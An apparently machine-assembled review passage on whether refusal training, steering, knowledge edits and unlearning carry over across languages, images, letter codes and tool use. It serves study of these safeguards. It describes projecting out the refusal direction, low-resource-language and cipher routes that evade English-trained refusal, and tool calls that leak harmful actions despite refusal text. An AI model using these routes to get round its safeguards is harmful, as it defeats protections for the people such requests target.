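# Whether a change made to a language model through one kind of input carries over to other languages, images, encodings and tools

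## What counts as an edit, a route and a transfer?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. After this main training, developers usually change what the model does. They correct single facts, make it forget private or copyrighted material, train it to decline dangerous requests, or push its internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. An *edit* is any such deliberate change to a trained model's behavior. Developers mostly make an edit with one kind of input, usually English text, but users give the model many kinds.

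Suppose someone asks a model for the home address of a named private citizen. They could write the request in English, in Yoruba (a West African *low-resource language*, meaning one with little text available for training models), or in a code that swaps every letter for another. They could replace the name with a photograph and ask, "Where does this person live?" They could also send the plain English request in a chat where the model can use tools, such as a directory search. Each of these forms is a *route*. If a developer has trained the model, in English, to decline such requests, does that edit cover all five routes?

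The *source route* is the one the developer used to make the edit, and a *target route* is a different one used to test it. *Transfer* is the share of the edit's effect on the source route that also appears on the target route.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A vision-language model does the same with an image, converting it into vectors that the same network can process. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the state of token $i$ after layer $l$ as

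$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ is the contribution of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token separately. Every layer reads the running vector, called the *residual stream*, and adds to it. The numbers in this vector at any moment are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

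The Yoruba sentence and the photograph enter this stream as vectors very different from those of the English sentence. An edit made in English is unlikely to affect them unless the layers turn inputs with the same meaning into similar vectors, called a *shared representation*.

### Four kinds of edit

**Refusal training** works by example. The developer collects harmful requests $x$, writes a refusal $y$ for each, and adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ (the numbers that training sets) to make those refusals more probable, by minimizing $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to request $x$. This is supervised fine-tuning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, name it together with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which learns from people's comparisons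 between answers, as the notable ways of instilling refusal. A popular shortcut for learning from comparisons is direct preference optimization (DPO). It takes a preferred answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$ to the same request and minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l}\right)\right]$$

where $\rho_w$ is the preferred answer's probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (normally the model before this training), $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the worse answer, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. The loss falls when the refusal gains probability, relative to the reference, compared with the compliant answer. Neither formula contains anything about harm, or about English. All of that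 comes from the examples, so the formulas leave open what the model will do with a request that looks nothing like them.

**A steering vector** is a direction in the residual stream that a developer adds or removes while the model runs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, build one from pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. One letter shows the behavior they want to control, the other its opposite. They record the activations $\mathbf{a}_L$ at layer $L$ for both and average the difference:

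$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \left[\mathbf{a}_L(p, c_{+}) - \mathbf{a}_L(p, c_{-})\right]$$

They then add $v$, scaled by a chosen multiplier, at every token after the user's prompt. The earlier *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) took the difference from a single pair of prompts, which gives a noisier vector.

For refusal, Wang and colleagues subtract the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones, using 128 of each. They scale the difference to length one to get the *refusal direction* $\hat r$. Adding it to an activation $x$, $x' = x + \alpha \hat r$, makes the model refuse more. Projecting it out, $x' = x - \hat r \hat r^{\top} x$, removes the part of the activation that lies along it. For example, in two dimensions with $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$, adding at strength $\alpha = 1$ gives $(4, 4)$ and projecting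 out gives $(0, 4)$. They add the direction at one layer but project it out at all layers and token positions, presumably because a later layer could otherwise add it back.

**Knowledge editing** changes the model's answer about one fact. The method of Meng and colleagues, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one weight matrix $W$ inside a middle-layer MLP as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $Wk$. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first feed the model short texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the activations at the last token of the name. That average is the key $k_*$. Next they search for a value $v_*$ which, put in at that point, makes the model answer "Paris" while its other predictions about the subject stay close to what they were. Finally they change the matrix by

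$$\Delta W = r\,\frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}, \qquad r = v_* - W k_*$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces and keeps the disturbance to other stored facts small. Two methods that build on this one appear often in the literature. MEMIT writes many facts at once across several layers, and AlphaEdit confines the change to directions that existing keys do not use.

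**Unlearning** is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge, the *forget set*, while leaving the rest, the retain set, alone. The ideal result would match a model that had never seen the forget set, but retraining from scratch costs too much. The simplest substitute, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards and lowers the probability of the correct answers by minimizing $\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$ over the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show why this tends to wreck the model: the push does not weaken after the answer has gone, so the weights keep drifting until the output is gibberish. Their remedy, NPO, is DPO with the preferred answer left out:

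$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, that weight is 1 at the start, about 0.18 once an answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, and 0.02 at a hundredth, so training pushes less on answers it has already suppressed. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

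Other unlearning methods train the model to replace the answer with something else. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) uses DPO with an "I don't know" reply as the preferred answer and the true answer as the dispreferred one. In the benchmark *RWKU* (2024), "DPO" instead means training the model to prefer a false description of the target, which is closer to a knowledge edit than to a refusal. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) treats the two as separate methods, which seems wise. Refusal tuning, which some papers call "rejection tuning", doesn't compare answers. It fine-tunes the model on questions about the target paired with a reply such as "I do not know the answer", the example in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026). It uses the same loss as refusal training by example.

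All these losses act on the probability of outputs, and nothing in their formulas favors *removal*, where the model no longer stores the knowledge. A model can also satisfy them through *suppression*, where it still stores the knowledge but no longer expresses it.

### Changing weights and acting at run time

Refusal training, knowledge editing and unlearning change the model's weights, while a steering vector leaves them unchanged, so the developer has to apply it on every run.

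One might expect a change to the weights to transfer better, since every later input passes through the same weights whatever its route. But a weight change does something only when the right activations arrive. For ROME this is a matter of arithmetic. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, ask what happens when a developer edits with the English key $k_1$ and the same subject, named in another language, produces the key $k_2$. Write $\langle a, b \rangle = a^{\top} C^{-1} b$ for how much two keys $a$ and $b$ have in common once $C$ is taken into account. The matrix then delivers the change $r$ multiplied by

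$$\alpha_{1,2} = \frac{\langle k_1, k_2 \rangle}{\langle k_1, k_1 \rangle}$$

If the two keys are identical, $\alpha_{1,2}$ is 1 and the edit carries over in full. If they have nothing in common by this measure, $\alpha_{1,2}$ is 0 and the edit has no effect in that language. Fine-tuning has no such simple formula, but its effect also depends on the incoming activations.

A developer can add a steering vector to the stream whatever the input, but the later layers may respond to that direction differently, or hardly at all, when the surrounding activations come from a photograph. Projection has an effect only if the activation has a component along $\hat r$. If a Yoruba request produces an activation of $(0, 4)$ in the toy example above, projection removes nothing.

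Panickssery and colleagues found a similar contrast between answer formats. Fine-tuning for or against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to open-ended answers, but steering did. This was one behavior of seven, so the result is only suggestive.

### The source-by-target table

To measure transfer, researchers make the same edit on each of several routes and test each edited model on all of them. The rows of the resulting table are source routes and the columns are target routes. The numbers below are invented and give the percentage of questions about a forget set that a model answers correctly.

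| | Asked in English | Asked in German | Asked with a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Unlearned in English | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Unlearned in German | 45 | 8 | 54 |
| Unlearned with photographs | 30 | 35 | 6 |

The cells where source and target are the same (10, 8 and 6) show whether the edit worked at all, and the other edited cells show transfer. Transfer can be stronger in one direction than in the other. Here, unlearning with photographs lowers the English score from 90 to 30, while unlearning in English barely changes the photograph score. A summary therefore has to give the direction of transfer. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses $T \to M$ for an edit made with text and tested with text plus an image, and $M \to T$ for the reverse. Xiang and colleagues need a third label because they also vary the language in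 which the model learned the facts.

Without the "No edit" row, the other rows can be badly misleading. Suppose projecting out the refusal direction lowers a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 5% in English and from 20% to 5% in Yoruba. The drop is 90 points in English and 15 in Yoruba, which looks like only about 17% transfer, but the edit removed three quarters of the Yoruba refusals. This is a floor effect, because an edit cannot remove much of a behavior that is already mostly absent. Real models can have baselines this far apart. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, before any edit, complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Training that adds refusals has the opposite problem, a ceiling effect, since even a perfect edit adds only two points on a route where the model already refuses 98% of harmful requests.

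Results can also mislead when the model could not do the task on the target route even before the edit. Suppose unlearning takes the English score from 90% to 9%, and the score on the same questions in letter code from 4% to 3%. The code score is low because the model could hardly read the code before unlearning, but someone who looks only at the edited model will see 3% against 9% and conclude that forgetting is more thorough in code. Refusal tests have the same problem, since a model that cannot decode a request gives no harmful answer to it, and a grader who counts only harmful answers will record perfect safety.

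Some published tests of unlearning cover facts that the model had not learned well beforehand. When Xiang and colleagues taught a model facts in English, it scored 93 on them in English but only 10 to 15 in the four other languages, before any unlearning. They report these starting scores, so readers can judge how much knowledge there was to remove in each language. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, found a more basic problem in two prominent benchmarks for vision-language models, where the models had never properly memorized the invented people they were supposed to forget. Liu and colleagues guard against this by choosing as targets only people, landmarks and other entities that the models already recognize both by name and from a picture.

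### Correcting for the starting level

Let $B_t$ be the score on route $t$ before the edit and $A_{s,t}$ the score there after an edit made on route $s$. For an edit meant to lower the score, normalized transfer is

$$T_{s \to t} = \frac{(B_t - A_{s,t})/B_t}{(B_s - A_{s,s})/B_s}$$

The numerator is the fraction of the behavior that disappeared on the target route, and the denominator is the same fraction on the source route. A value of 1 means the edit worked equally well on both routes, and 0 means it had no effect on the target. In the Yoruba example, the measure gives 0.75 divided by 0.95, or 0.79, where the raw comparison gave 0.17. Applied to the table, it gives 0.56 from English to German and 0.19 from English to photographs. For an edit meant to raise a score, dividing by the largest possible increase, $100 - B_t$, makes more sense than dividing by the starting level.

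This measure differs from paper to paper. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, use a ratio of relative gains, averaged over several benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also compute the relative reductions, but subtract one from the other, so their results are a penalty in percentage points. Figures from different papers are therefore not interchangeable, even when they are all called "normalized".

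Dividing by the starting level is also unreliable when the model could barely use a route before the edit. In the letter-code example, the formula gives 0.28. On a test of 100 questions, that reflects one lost answer. Losing two would give 0.56, and losing none would give zero. Yang and colleagues warn that a low starting accuracy can produce a high index alongside poor absolute performance, and they treat their index as a supplement to the accuracies. It is safer to test only questions that the model answers correctly on both routes before the edit, or to report that the cell can't be interpreted.

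The usual measure of transfer between languages, the gap between source and target accuracy, can also mislead when models differ in how well they handle the source language. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) studies how far ability carries from one language to another, with no edit involved. On one benchmark, the gap grew from 2.7 points for the smallest Gemma-3 model to 6.4 for the largest, because the larger model was better at the source language, which left more room for a gap. The paper's own transfer score, which compares questions of equal difficulty in the source language, rose from 58.4 to 77.2 out of 100.

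### Where tools fit

A chat with tools is hard to place in such a table because a *tool call*, the model's structured request to run an outside function, is strictly an output. Offering tools also changes the input. In the scenarios in *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the user's request, system instructions and a description of each tool, which gives the function's name, its arguments and their allowed values. The model can then answer in text, propose tool calls, or do both. After a call runs, the text it returns, called the *tool result*, becomes further input.

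A chat with tools differs from a plain chat in both its input, which includes tool descriptions, and its output, which can include tool calls. Either difference could cause a failure to refuse. The added text might interfere with *recognition*, the step in which the model represents a request as harmful. Or recognition might work, but *refusal*, the step in which the model acts on it by declining, might apply only to prose and not to tool calls, because the training examples contained only prose. Asking for a text answer while keeping the tool descriptions in the prompt would help distinguish these two causes.

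The result also depends on what the grader counts. Bonás and colleagues record a violation whenever a response proposes a valid tool call that has outside consequences and advances the harmful request, even if the accompanying text is a refusal. Harmless lookups do not count. Suppose the model in the opening example refuses to give out the address but, in the same response, sends a call that publishes it on a web page. A grader who reads only the text would score the English edit as fully transferred, while one who follows their rule would count the response as a failure.

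## Do different inputs meet in one internal representation?

The usual account of how a shared representation comes about divides the model's layers into three stages. Early layers convert the input, whatever its form, into a representation of its meaning. Middle layers work on that representation, and late layers turn the result into the required output, such as a sentence in Yoruba. For a request $x$ that arrives by route $r$ and calls for output form $o$, this gives

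$$\text{answer} = D_o(M(E_r(x)))$$

If the early part $E_r$ differs by route and the late part $D_o$ differs by output, but all of them share the middle part $M$, then the effect of an edit depends on which part is changed. A change to $M$ should affect every route, while a change to the early layers that handle English should affect only English requests. A change to the late layers that produce English should affect all English replies, including those to Yoruba requests, but not Yoruba replies. A test that asks and answers in the same language can't distinguish a change to the early English layers from a change to the late ones.

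The stages cannot be as distinct as the formula suggests. Layers add to the residual stream without erasing it, so information about the input's form can remain alongside its meaning. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) gives a looser version, $z = z_C + z_\ell$, where $z_C$ represents the concept and $z_\ell$ the language, in separate sets of directions. An edit that changes only $z_C$ would still affect every language.

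### Reading the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, in *Do Llamas Work in English?* A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. They used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the activations into word probabilities after every layer instead of only after the last. This shows which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

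In the 80-layer version, the first 40 layers spread their guesses almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word dominated, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers as holding concepts that lie nearer to English words than to words in other languages. This is more careful than concluding that the model translates its input into English and works in that language. By their measure, middle-layer activations lay only about a fifth as close to the output words as those words lie to one another. Most of each activation therefore pointed in directions that the logit lens can't detect. These directions could carry meaning and context that belong to no language's vocabulary.

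In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend the stronger claim that these models do. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which had the most multilingual training. The Mandarin figures are the easiest to interpret because Dutch, French and German share some spellings with English, so a word like "water" can't be assigned to either language. English equivalents appeared far more often for nouns and verbs than for articles and prepositions, at least in Llama and Aya.

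### Swapping activations between prompts

The logit lens shows what an observer can read out of an activation, but not how the model uses it. To study that, Dumas and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They then copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. At layers up to 11, the output was still "lemon" in Chinese. Patching at layers 12 to 16 changed the language but not the concept, giving "lemon" in Italian. Patching at later layers changed both, giving "book" in Italian.

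In a second experiment, the researchers averaged activations for "book" from prompts in five different language pairs and put the average in place of the activation for "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model produced the Chinese word for "book", with higher probability than when the activation came from a single prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been an incoherent mixture. Averaging several prompts in the same language pair did not raise the probability in this way. The improvement from averaging across language pairs also appeared in other models, including Llama 2 70B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23.

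Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging experiment on 26 versions of one small model, EuroLLM-1.7B, saved at different points in its training. The averaged concepts worked from early in training. English output gained most from the swap, Chinese less, and Russian, which had a smaller share of the training data, least. When they read the outputs, they also found that some of the apparent improvement had little to do with better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "avocado" and "lawyer", and averaging over languages that use two separate words removes the ambiguity. The gain Dumas and colleagues found probably has partly the same cause. That would make it weaker evidence of a cleaner concept, but their argument requires only that the average still works.

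These experiments concern single nouns. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles a slightly more complex task, giving the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, recurring patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts, and found that the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each question. They had to set the new features to about six times their normal strength, which suggests that these features are only part of the mechanism. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

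### Code, images and sound

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence on inputs other than languages in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They first confirmed on 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs that translations produce more similar activations than unrelated sentences do, most clearly in the middle layers. In comparable tests on other kinds of input, the activations for "5+3" resembled those for "two plus six" more than those for sums with a different value. The activations for images likewise resembled those for their own captions more than those for other captions, and the same was true of sound clips and their labels.

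Internal representations of images match those of words only loosely. When the vision-language model LLaVA processed plain patches of color, the vocabulary word nearest to its internal activation was the color's name at most a little over 20% of the time. That is far above chance, but the activations are still far from ones that the later layers would treat just like the word "red".

Wu and colleagues also intervened on sums such as "4=1+" by adding the difference between the activations for English "two" and "three". In more than 90% of cases, the model wrote 2 instead of 3 and then added "+1" to make the sum correct. This correction may not show, as they suggest, that the intervention changed the model's reasoning, since a model that has just written "4=1+2" and can add will continue with "+1" anyway. They also intervened at layer 25 in Llama-3 and layer 30 in Llama-2, late enough (the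 small versions of both have 32 layers) that the change may have acted on the output stage. Their test on Python code is less open to these objections. When they added a vector made from the English words "start" and "end" at layer 17, Llama-2 changed a call with one argument into a call with two in up to 67% of 159 cases. They could also make the vision-language model Chameleon name the wrong color by replacing the activations of a colored image with the vector for another color's English name.

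### A neutral space or an English-centered one?

The evidence so far fits two versions of the hypothesis. In the neutral version, every language maps into a shared space that isn't specific to any of them. In the English-centered version, other languages map, with some error, into the space the model uses for English. The two versions make different predictions about the direction of transfer.

The factor $\alpha_{1,2}$ that Verma and colleagues derived for knowledge edits makes the difference concrete. Take $C$ as the identity matrix, give the shared concept a squared length of 1, and let each language add a component of its own with squared length 0.25, at right angles to everything else. In the neutral version English has such a component too. In the English-centered version it has none, because the English activation is the concept. An edit then carries over by these factors:

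| Edit made in → tested in | Neutral | English-centered |
|---|---|---|
| English → German | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| German → English | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| German → French | 0.8 | 0.8 |

So under the English-centered version, English is the best language in which to make an edit, but not the easiest for edits made in other languages to reach. The two versions are hard to tell apart in practice. Models are trained on far more English than any other language, so even in a neutral space English might have the smallest language-specific component and look like the center. Under both versions, edits should also transfer poorly to a low-resource language whose activations barely reach the shared space.

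Models in which English doesn't dominate help test whether English is the center of a shared representation. In Baichuan-2, trained mainly on Chinese, Wu and colleagues found that representations of English text pass through a stage closer to Chinese words. In BLOOM, which has a more even mixture of training languages, no language stood out in the middle layers, but translations still had similar representations. Any center therefore comes from the training data. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on the same English documents plus text in one of eight other languages. The positions of English concepts differed with the second language, and on average the differences were largest in the middle layers. This fits poorly with the idea that English is a fixed frame that other languages enter.

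Körner and colleagues found that for Chinese and Russian output, concept activations taken from English alone worked no better than an average over other languages. This is only weak evidence against an English center, because the average pooled dozens of language pairs and the English activation came from only one. Schut and colleagues found that steering vectors made in English generally worked best even when the model was writing in another language. This could mean that the shared space is centered on English, or that the space is neutral and English activations are cleaner. On balance, the results favor a shared space that leans toward the dominant training language.

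Language models do not automatically develop a shared space for different languages. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measures how much more English sentences and their Mandarin translations activate the same internal concepts than mismatched pairs do. The difference was close to zero in GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English, and larger in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

### Language stays in the activations

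The middle layers hold more than meaning, since one can also tell from them which language the input was in. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify about 200 languages from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. They also ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament through the model in Spanish, Portuguese and French. At layer 8 of 16, the activations for at least 98% of the sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to either of the other averages.

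This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, because the two groups asked different questions. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, the first for meaning and the second for language. English "cat" is at (1, 5), Spanish "gato" (cat) is at (1, −5) and English "tax" is at (−1, 5). Words cluster by language, since "cat" is much closer to "tax" (a distance of 2) than to "gato" (10). Translations still match, because "cat" is the English word nearest to "gato" (10, compared with 10.2 for "tax"). An edit that acts on the first coordinate would treat "cat" and "gato" alike, however large the second coordinate is. Martins and Dunn accept that their results, which come from one small model, don't rule out shared concepts.

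The second coordinate in this example corresponds to a language vector, which researchers can compute. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) did this by running parallel texts in English and another language through a model and averaging the difference in activations at one layer. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B math problems in 12 languages, each after a few worked examples in English, and in most cases added the vector for the problem's language to the activations of part or all of the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 61.0% to 65.9%. Using the vector for the most closely related language instead gave 63.6%, and using the one for the most distant language gave 62.1%. A random vector of the same length gave 62.4%, so some of the gain has nothing to do with language. The language vectors also cluster by language family and script, so they are unlikely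 to be noise.

Language vectors fit the sum $z = z_C + z_\ell$, a concept part plus a language part, rather well. On this simple model, steering should cross languages more easily than knowledge edits do, because the subtraction that produces a steering vector from English prompts cancels the language part, while the key of a ROME edit keeps it. In the calculation above, raising the squared length of the language part from 0.25 to 1 lowers the neutral factor from 0.8 to 0.5, even though the concept is the same in both languages.

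The stronger evidence against a shared representation is that models answer the same question differently in different languages. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models the same multiple-choice questions in several languages. They used the logit lens to compare the probability of each answer in the question's language with the probability of its English translation. Small models gave English answers higher probability in the middle layers, while larger ones shifted toward the question's language, starting at layer 22 in Gemma 2 27B.

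The more a model favored the question's own language, the less its answers tended to agree with those it gave in other languages. The correlation varied a lot. For the 3B, 7B and 32B versions of Qwen, it was −0.4, −0.2 and 0.0 on a reading test in 122 languages, but −0.9 for all three on a commonsense test in ten. Low-resource languages alone could produce such a correlation if the model both represents them less like English and answers less well in them. Lim and colleagues addressed this problem in a further experiment by adding the average difference between English activations and those of the question's language. This made small models more accurate and brought their answers closer to the English ones, while subtracting it lowered accuracy. The method had much less effect on large models.

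The finding that larger models rely less on the English-like space seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that the larger of its two models shared more features, but the two findings use different measures. The logit lens measures how close an activation is to English or native words, while Anthropic counted features that respond to the same text in several languages. A large model could share more concepts and still prepare its answer in the user's language earlier. This is a guess, because no experiment here has measured both in the same model.

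### Why similar activations are not enough

Similar activations on two routes show that information is present in the same form on both, but not that the model uses it to produce a given behavior on both. For example, a model could score each request 1 or 0 for being harmful and 1 or 0 for being in English, and decline when the sum exceeds 1.5. It would decline a harmful English request, which scores 2, but comply with a harmful Yoruba request, which scores 1, even though the harm score is the same in both languages. In the terms used earlier, recognition would have transferred but refusal would not. Training on English examples alone wouldn't penalize this rule, because every harmful request in the training set is also in English.

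To rule this out, researchers have to change the shared part on the target route and check whether the behavior changes too. The swapping experiments did this for translating nouns and finding opposites, and Wu and colleagues did it for sums, function calls and color names. All of these tasks require the model to use the meaning of the input. Refusal is different, since a model can represent a request accurately and still answer it instead of refusing.

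## Does refusal trained in English hold in other languages?

Wang and colleagues built a dataset called PolyRefuse to measure how well refusal holds across languages. They used Google Translate to translate harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages, then gave three small open models 572 harmful requests in each language. They translated the answers back into English and used another model, WildGuard, to classify each one as a refusal or not. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with in five of the languages.

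| Model | English | German | Chinese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

In ten of the 13 other languages, Llama's refusal rate was within ten points of its English rate. The rate was clearly lower in Japanese and Korean, and the model almost never refused in Yoruba. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found a similar drop in Somali, where the same Llama model refused 7 of 100 harmful requests, compared with all 100 in English.

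These models all date from 2024. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in ten African languages, using translations that native speakers had checked. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how safely each model handled harmful and harmless requests, from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7 and 87.8, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. The gap has narrowed to a few points in the two commercial models, but not in every new model. Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from 2026, scored 46.3 in the African languages and 82.2 in English.

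Refusal trained in English seems to carry over well to other major languages. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests, regardless of which parts of the prompt were in English, Spanish or Chinese. Evidence on commercial models is more limited for poorly covered languages. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash had a refusal rate of about 90% in English and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language, but it tested only 14 requests per language.

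A model's refusal rate for harmful requests isn't always highest in English. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Gemma-3-27B refused 71.9% of harmful requests in English, 91.5% in Telugu and 93.0% in Kannada, while Qwen3-32B refused 80.9% in English, 66.8% in Telugu and 63.8% in Kannada. A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at recognizing harm in that language. A model that is unsure what a Kannada sentence means might refuse more requests of every kind, and these rates can't rule that out because they cover only harmful requests.

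Developers' own tests often leave out the languages where the gap is widest. The refusal test in xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) covers English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers 18 languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa.

### What counts as complying

Machine translation can make a harmful request less harmful, and a model that answers the milder version hasn't failed. Wang and colleagues checked for this by translating the requests back and measuring how closely they matched the originals in meaning. Dutch scored 91 out of 100 and Yoruba 72, so some of the Yoruba gap may come from the translations. Most of it probably doesn't, because Azime and colleagues found a large gap for the same Llama model with checked translations.

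Results also depend on how answers are graded. Azime and colleagues describe "incidental non-assistance", where an answer gives no help because it is garbled or incomplete. Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.4 out of 100 for language quality in African languages, against 74.1 in English, so much of its output in those languages must have been poor. A grader that checks only for harmful content counts a garbled answer as safe, while one that checks for refusals may count it as compliance, which makes the model look less safe than it is. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a joint testing exercise in which human judgment overrode the automatic judge. It found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though the gap varied with the type of harm.

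### Training refusal in English alone

We can't tell from these figures how far English training carries over, because the models' developers may have trained refusal in other languages too. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) controlled for this in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had already removed the refusal direction, then used DPO to teach refusal again from 2,889 English examples. They tested 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer. The "smaller" languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

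| Training | 8B model, English | 8B model, smaller languages | 70B model, English | 70B model, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 59.0 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| English only | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.05 | 9.1 |
| All 12 languages | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The authors conclude that training in English alone is insufficient. That is fair for the 70B model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian requests. But most of the edit carried over, since the 70B model's normalized transfer from English to the smaller languages is 0.87 by the earlier formula. The comparison also gives training in all 12 languages an advantage, because it used 12 times as many examples.

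Oddly, the smaller model did better, possibly because it learned to refuse in English. After English-only training, the 8B model replied in the language of the request much less often, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language. Switching to English to refuse isn't rare, though it may be a crude way to make refusal work in other languages. The safest open model that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-20b, almost always refused with the same English sentence.

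They also trained the 8B model on each language separately. After training in English, the model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests, compared with 8.1% after training in Latvian. After training in Latvian, it gave harmful answers to 35.0% of English requests. Adjusted for the starting levels, transfer is about 0.90 from English to Latvian and 0.63 from Latvian to English. This is the pattern to expect if the shared representation leans toward English.

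Two features of the design probably make refusal trained in English appear to carry over to other languages better than it generally does. First, removing the refusal direction leaves the rest of the original safety training in place, so the new training may have reconnected an existing mechanism that already worked in several languages. Second, all 12 languages are European, and none has as little training data as Yoruba.

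### Recognition and refusal as two steps

Wang and colleagues suggest that refusal collapses in Yoruba because the model fails to recognize harmful requests, even though it has a working way to refuse in every language. They computed a refusal direction separately in each language, and these directions were nearly parallel, so a model that refuses in German does so along much the same direction as in English. But in languages other than English, the activations for harmful and harmless requests lay closer together, and those for harmful requests that the models answered fell between the two groups.

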